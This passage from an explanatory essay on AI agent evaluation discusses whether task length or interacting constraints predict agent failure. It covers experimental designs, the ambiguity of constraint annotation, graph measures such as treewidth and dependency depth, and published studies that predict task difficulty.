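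If only time affects success, the agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. If only constraints do, it is 6 constraints. If both do, there is no single horizon, because the agent has a 50% chance of success with 10 constraints on a 32-minute task but with only 2 on a 128-minute task. In that case, adding a constraint lowers the chance of success as much as a 19% increase in human time. If neither does, success may still vary a lot between tasks. For example, the agent might always solve the half that resemble tasks it saw in training and never solve the other half.

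An experiment would need about 100 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 69% and 50%. Repeating the same tasks helps much less than adding new ones, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task.

Even a useless term improves an equation's fit to the data used to fit it. The researcher should therefore check the predictions on new tasks, and preferably on whole families of tasks left out of the fitting, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

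The equation also assumes that every added constraint adds the same amount of difficulty, c. But random logic problems get harder and then easier again as constraints are added. Even the flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian used for human time wouldn't capture this, because difficulty never falls along it. The value of c may also differ between agents, and could be close to zero for one with a constraint solver.

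Other properties of the tasks need their own terms, or their effects will be attributed to c. The most important is the amount of work. Another is how easy the result is to verify, which a language model can rate, as in *Agent psychometrics* (2026).

### Tasks that separate length from links

Collecting enough short, tight tasks and long, loose ones may require building them on purpose. Peng and colleagues propose a design for coding agents that varies dependency depth and local difficulty separately:

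| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow chain | Independent repairs with tests that help locate each fault | Independent repairs with ambiguous failures or security requirements |
| Deep chain | A migration in explicit steps, with strong checks along the way | A migration across several modules, with little feedback and difficult recovery |

A migration moves software to a new setup, such as a different database layout. Comparing the two rows shows the effect of depth, provided the tasks have the same number of stages and the agent does equally well on single stages. Comparing the columns shows the effect of local difficulty.

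The design doesn't vary interacting constraints or control human time, although Peng and colleagues note that two tasks of the same duration can have very different structures. It therefore needs another condition in which tasks take people equally long but have different numbers of links.

For example, an agent might have to reschedule appointments at a clinic. In the loose version, every appointment has its own doctor and room, so the agent can move each one separately. In the tight version, the appointments share three doctors and two rooms. Suppose people take an hour to reschedule either twelve appointments in the loose version or seven in the tight version.

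Links slow people down too, so the tight version has to be smaller to take them the same time. This makes the test stricter, because with seven appointments instead of twelve, the agent has fewer chances to make an ordinary mistake. If it still fails more often on the tight version, compounding is an unlikely explanation. If it does equally well on both versions, human time already accounts for any difficulty the links add.

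The experimenter can also make the task longer without adding links, for instance by asking the agent to send thirty separate reminder letters after it has moved the seven appointments. Some work of this kind takes people a long time but takes agents little effort. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) points out that a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, while a person would need days.

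Peng and colleagues recommend giving agents two versions of a task, one that lists the stages and one that states only the goal, since a list can reveal where the problem lies. Links can be tested the same way. An agent that fails when it has to discover that two appointments share a room, but succeeds when told, has trouble finding constraints rather than reconciling them.

### One task with ten links, five or none

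Nguyen and Fithian ask whether a given annotation has the same objective meaning in every task. An hour roughly does, but what counts as one constraint is much less clear.

Suppose an agent has to convert an online shop's stored prices from euros with decimals to a different unit. The change affects five files, which all have to use the same unit: the database layout, an import script, the checkout, the invoice template and the interface that other programs call.

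One annotator draws a node for each of the five files and links every pair that must agree, which makes ten links. Another adds a separate node for the choice of unit and links each file to it, which makes five links. The treewidth is 4 in the first graph and 1 in the second.

If the instructions say that the new unit is cents, a third annotator can reasonably count no links, because no choice in one file limits the choices in another. The agent can still overlook the invoice template and bill customers a hundred times too much, but that would be a missed requirement rather than a set of incompatible choices. Fixing the departure date in CRAB-Bench removed links in the same way.

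Some of the ten links are also redundant. If the database agrees with the import script, and the import script agrees with the checkout, then the database agrees with the checkout. Four links are enough to connect all five files, and the other six follow from them. Counting only the smallest sufficient set would be a clear rule, but it would ignore that a redundant constraint can make a task easier by stating a consequence the agent would otherwise have to work out.

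To deal with this ambiguity, Peng and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several reasonable ways of dividing up the tasks. They would call a conclusion robust only if its direction is the same each time. For the price change, this would mean fitting the joint equation once with shared decisions as separate nodes and once without.

### Weak, clerical and hidden constraints

Constraints also differ in strength. A budget of €5,000 makes no difference to a trip that can't cost more than €2,000. One way to weight a constraint is to count how many times it halves the number of combinations. A constraint that allows half of them gets a weight of 1, one that allows a quarter gets 2, and one that allows 99% gets about 0.01.

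For the trip with four choices, the 10,000 combinations amount to about 13.3 doublings. Six constraints, each with a weight of 2, remove 12 of these and leave 1.3, or about 2.4 valid trips. The weights can be added because the constraints in that example are independent. Calculating the weights requires a list of all the options, which exists for a database of flights but not for the possible ways to write a program.

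Even a strong constraint may be of little interest. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for the benchmark Terminal Bench, uses the term "clerical difficulty" for failures over formatting details, such as a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. In an unweighted count, a formatting rule like this has the same weight as a delivery deadline that affects every other decision.

An annotator may also miss some constraints. Bercovich describes tests that check for things nobody requested, such as whether a particular library is installed, and reference solutions that rely on knowledge the agent couldn't have. An annotator who works from the instructions will therefore count fewer constraints than one who works from the tests.

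It would help to record separately which constraints the instructions state and which an agent can discover by looking around. A constraint an agent can't discover at all is a fault in the task, and the experimenter should fix it before counting anything.

A study should compare annotators' graphs as well as their link totals, because two annotators can find the same number of links without finding the same ones. If each finds six links but only three are the same, their totals match, but they agree on only a third of the nine links found between them.

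Disagreement between annotators would also distort the joint equation. Random errors in measuring a variable usually make its effect look smaller. If people's times and the number of constraints rise together, the estimated effect of the one measured more precisely will also include part of the other's effect. Timing people carefully but counting constraints carelessly would therefore make time look more important than it is. The opposite could happen with METR's longest tasks, because their human times are often estimates.

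### What to measure in the graph

Annotators who agree on a graph still have to decide which of its properties to use.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Pairs of choices that share a constraint | Treats a chain of three links and a triangle alike |
| Dependency depth | Stages on the longest chain | Misses choices that limit each other in no fixed order |
| Breadth | Total stages divided by depth | Doesn't show whether parallel stages compete for anything |
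| Treewidth | How many choices a solver has to consider together | Changes when someone rewrites the same constraints |
| Solver conflicts | Contradictions one program meets while searching | Depends on the solver and needs a formal version of the task |

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) combines depth and breadth under the name topological complexity. The agents in the study answered questions by calling tools that search databases or documents. One question was whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies. These four calls have a depth of 3, because the comparison depends on finding the parent company, which depends on looking up Instagram. The breadth is 4/3.

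Otani and colleagues fitted an equation much like the joint model, with terms for depth and breadth but none for human time. They fitted it separately for each combination of four models and three groups of questions. Greater depth and greater breadth were both associated with lower success in all twelve cases, and 23 of the 24 effects were statistically significant.

However, compounding errors could explain these effects, because increasing either depth or breadth adds calls. The number of calls is depth times breadth, so with a breadth of 2, increasing the depth from 3 to 4 increases the number of calls from six to eight. Topological complexity also doesn't measure interacting constraints, since looking up Google doesn't limit the options for looking up Instagram.

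Treewidth comes closer to measuring interaction, but it depends on how the annotator writes the constraints. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) describes the usual way to build the graph, which is to link every pair of variables that share a constraint. A single budget for ten purchases then produces 45 links and a treewidth of 9. If the annotator adds a running total after each purchase, which is closer to how people shop on a fixed budget, each constraint involves only three variables (the old total, the new purchase and the new total), and the treewidth falls to 2.

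Solver conflicts have the weakest support. Verma found that they didn't consistently predict how often models were right and didn't predict how much models wrote. The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra used a median of 8,385 tokens on networks that are hard for solvers and 9,998 on easy ones. These figures exclude runs that reached the token limit, and a follow-up with harder problems and a higher limit found no clear difference.

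### Predictions from graphs and from code

*CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 measures instead of choosing one. A language model wrote down each problem's variables and constraints in a fixed notation, and a program turned these into a graph. For problems about finding a route that visits every point once, 92.5% of the graphs were correct, compared with 68.0% when the model produced the graph directly. This suggests that software could do much of the counting, at least when the problem's text states every constraint.

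Hong and colleagues used the graphs to predict how often four models would solve 1,400 logic, mathematics and optimisation problems. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from the 41 measures scored 0.703, and those from a neural network that read the whole graph scored 0.730. The best method that didn't use graphs scored 0.691, using a language model's ratings of the abilities each problem required.

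The improvement is small. It also doesn't show that interaction is what matters, because the 41 measures include graph size and the number of mathematical and logical operations, which both partly reflect the amount of work. Hong and colleagues also didn't compare their predictions with human times.

Such totals can miss differences in difficulty, as two of their problems show. Both give the same six clues about the order in which seven golfers finished. One asks who came last, which a clue states outright, and the other asks who came second to last, which the solver has to work out. The problems match on 40 of the 41 measures, but a small Qwen model got the first question right in all ten attempts and the second wrong in all ten. A useful count would therefore include only the constraints that the agent needs for its answer.

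For real software, a program can count properties of the official fix. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used properties of the fix, the project and the instructions to predict whether an agent would solve each of 45,769 coding tasks. The predictions scored 0.863 on the same scale. The most important properties were the size of the project and the number of separate blocks of code the fix changed.

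A fragmented fix may contain many linked changes, but it may also be a simple renaming in forty places. The high score may also come partly from recognising projects. Al-Haque and Johnson tested their predictions on new tasks, but with about 29 tasks per project, most of those tasks probably came from projects that were also in the training data. A model could learn that agents do well on a project of a certain size without learning why. Testing on projects excluded from the training data would show how much of the score remains.

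Counting constraints from the fix can help explain why an agent failed, but someone deciding whether to give a bug to an agent can't count them this way because they don't have the fix yet.
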